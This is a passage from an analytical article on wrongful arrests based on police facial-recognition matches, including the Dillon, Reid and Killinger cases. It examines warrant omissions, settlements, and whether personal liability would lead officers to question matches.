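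The 93% score measures how similar two images are, not the chance that they show the same person. Florida's system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If each showed a different person, and only one in a million looked enough like the suspect to score 93%, the database would contain about 38 innocent lookalikes. Even if the culprit were in it too, someone choosing at random among the high scorers would be right only about one time in 39.

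O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon says he denied everything, explained that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January, another officer showed six photos to the restaurant's manager, who chose Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure.

Her identification was better evidence than the one in Robert Williams's case, because she had seen the suspect several times. But police built this lineup, too, around a lookalike that the software had picked, and they never showed the photos to the child.

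O'Connell also asked for records from automatic license plate readers. The readers had not detected either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the crime, the day before or the day after. The case then sat idle for six months. At the end of July 2024, O'Connell requested a warrant, which a judge signed the next day. The complaint lists several facts that O'Connell allegedly left out of the request.

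| Fact allegedly left out | How O'Connell knew it | Its weight against the match |
|---|---|---|
| The manager had called the suspect a regular customer | She told him in November 2023 | Strong, because Dillon lived more than 300 miles away |
| Plate readers had not detected Dillon's vehicles | He had asked for the search | Moderate, because readers don't cover every road and Dillon could have used another car |
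| Dillon denied the crime and described his scar | Dillon told him by phone | Weak for the denial, but police could have compared the scar with the video |
| The image was poor | He had circulated it to other agencies | Strong, because poor images make a match less reliable |
| Department policy treated matches only as leads | It was a written order | None about Dillon himself, but it would have told the judge not to read "93%" as proof |

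The request did say that the manager had picked the same man the software had. A judge reading it would see two pieces of evidence that seemed to support each other.

Dillon has a better argument about omissions than Woodruff had, because O'Connell allegedly knew all these facts. A court would still have to decide whether a request that included them would have shown probable cause. Some judges might find the manager's certainty sufficient, though it would be hard to reconcile with her description of a regular customer.

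Unlike Reno, Jacksonville Beach also had a policy, and the city can argue that O'Connell broke it by relying too heavily on the match. Dillon's lawyers reply that the policy didn't explain what corroboration an officer needed or what to tell a judge. A vague policy can help a city shift blame to an officer while giving the officer little help in deciding when to reject a match.

### Who paid and what changed

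Randal Reid's case ended with a larger known payment, a $200,000 settlement of his lawsuit. Police in Georgia had arrested him in November 2022 after an incorrect face match, on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited.

| Person arrested | Payment so far | Discipline reported | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killinger | Undisclosed settlement from the casino | None | Police training in September 2025 |
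| Dillon | None | None, and O'Connell became a corporal | None, but the lawsuit seeks new rules |
| Reid | $200,000 settlement | None known | None known |

O'Connell was promoted in December 2024, about four months after Dillon's arrest. The arrest evidently didn't stop him from advancing, though the promotion doesn't prove that the department approved of the investigation. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon, but no police agency has apologized.

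Detroit also paid Williams, but his settlement went further by requiring specific evidence and the approval of two commanders. The size of a payment may therefore matter less than whether the person suing insists on new rules. Someone with lost income and legal bills may reasonably prefer the money.

These cases involve few people, but relying on a match alone seems to be much more common. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 of the 23 police departments whose records it examined had arrested people identified by facial recognition without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, usually against the department's own policy. The investigation doesn't show how many of those people were innocent, or how often officers rejected a match.

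### Would personal liability make officers question matches?

The case for personal liability is that officers control the decision and often have the contrary evidence in front of them. Jager could have walked to Killinger's car. He would have had good reason to if he had expected to pay for a wrongful arrest himself, especially when the alternative to an arrest was to let a suspected trespasser go.

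Current law provides little of that pressure. Qualified immunity blocks many claims, and employers usually pay the rest. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that officers personally paid about 0.02% of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against police. Being sued is still unpleasant, and Jager had to answer questions under oath about his mistake. But the ACLU knew of only 15 wrongful arrests after face matches nationwide by June 2026, so an officer might reasonably expect never to face such a lawsuit.

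Suppose being sued does an officer 1,000 units of harm in money, time and stress, and one wrongful arrest in 50 leads to a lawsuit. The expected harm to the officer from a wrongful arrest is then 20 units. If dropping a correct match does the officer 60 units of harm, the officer will drop a match only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 75%. If one wrongful arrest in 10 led to a lawsuit, the expected harm would be 100 units and the threshold would fall to about 38%. Telling every defendant about the face search might therefore change officers' behavior more than larger damages would, because people can't sue over a false match they never learn about.

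Reno offers some evidence that suing an officer can help. The department trained its officers soon after Killinger sued Jager, before the city was a defendant. But the body camera video had also attracted national attention, and the city may have wanted to avoid further lawsuits. Nobody appears to have measured whether officers in Reno now reject more matches, or whether the rejected matches are wrong. Greater liability could also make officers drop correct matches in serious cases, which a count of wrongful arrests wouldn't include.

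### Would it make them look less, or write less?

The Woodruff ruling gave officers an incentive not to investigate further, and Dillon's case is consistent with that. O'Connell did investigate further, and his license plate search gave Dillon's lawyers one of their best arguments.

But an officer who has already found contrary evidence takes a greater risk by hiding it. ID Tech reports that in Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit, the Kentucky judge saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. That detective lost immunity at an early stage of the case, while Jager kept it for the arrest but still faces a claim over his report. Under these rulings, liability gives officers much more reason to disclose what they know than to investigate further.

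Some officers have left the face search out of their records. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief supporting a defendant in a Cleveland murder investigation, accuses a detective of removing every mention of facial recognition from a search warrant request, despite a warning that the match was only a lead. The New York Times reported in 2023 that a detective's sworn statement in Reid's case attributed the identification to a "credible source" without mentioning the software.

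Fear of being sued is only one possible reason for these omissions. Even with complete immunity, a detective who wants a warrant has reason to leave out anything that might make a judge refuse it. If O'Connell deliberately left out the plate search, he made the warrant easier to get but increased his legal risk if anyone discovered the omission, which seems more like confidence in the match than fear of a lawsuit.

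Records that officers don't write make such omissions easier to discover. Jager's camera recorded him examining the license that his report allegedly didn't describe fairly, and a crime analyst handled O'Connell's request for plate data. Dillon's phone call may be harder to prove, because unless someone recorded it, a jury might have to choose between his memory of it and O'Connell's.
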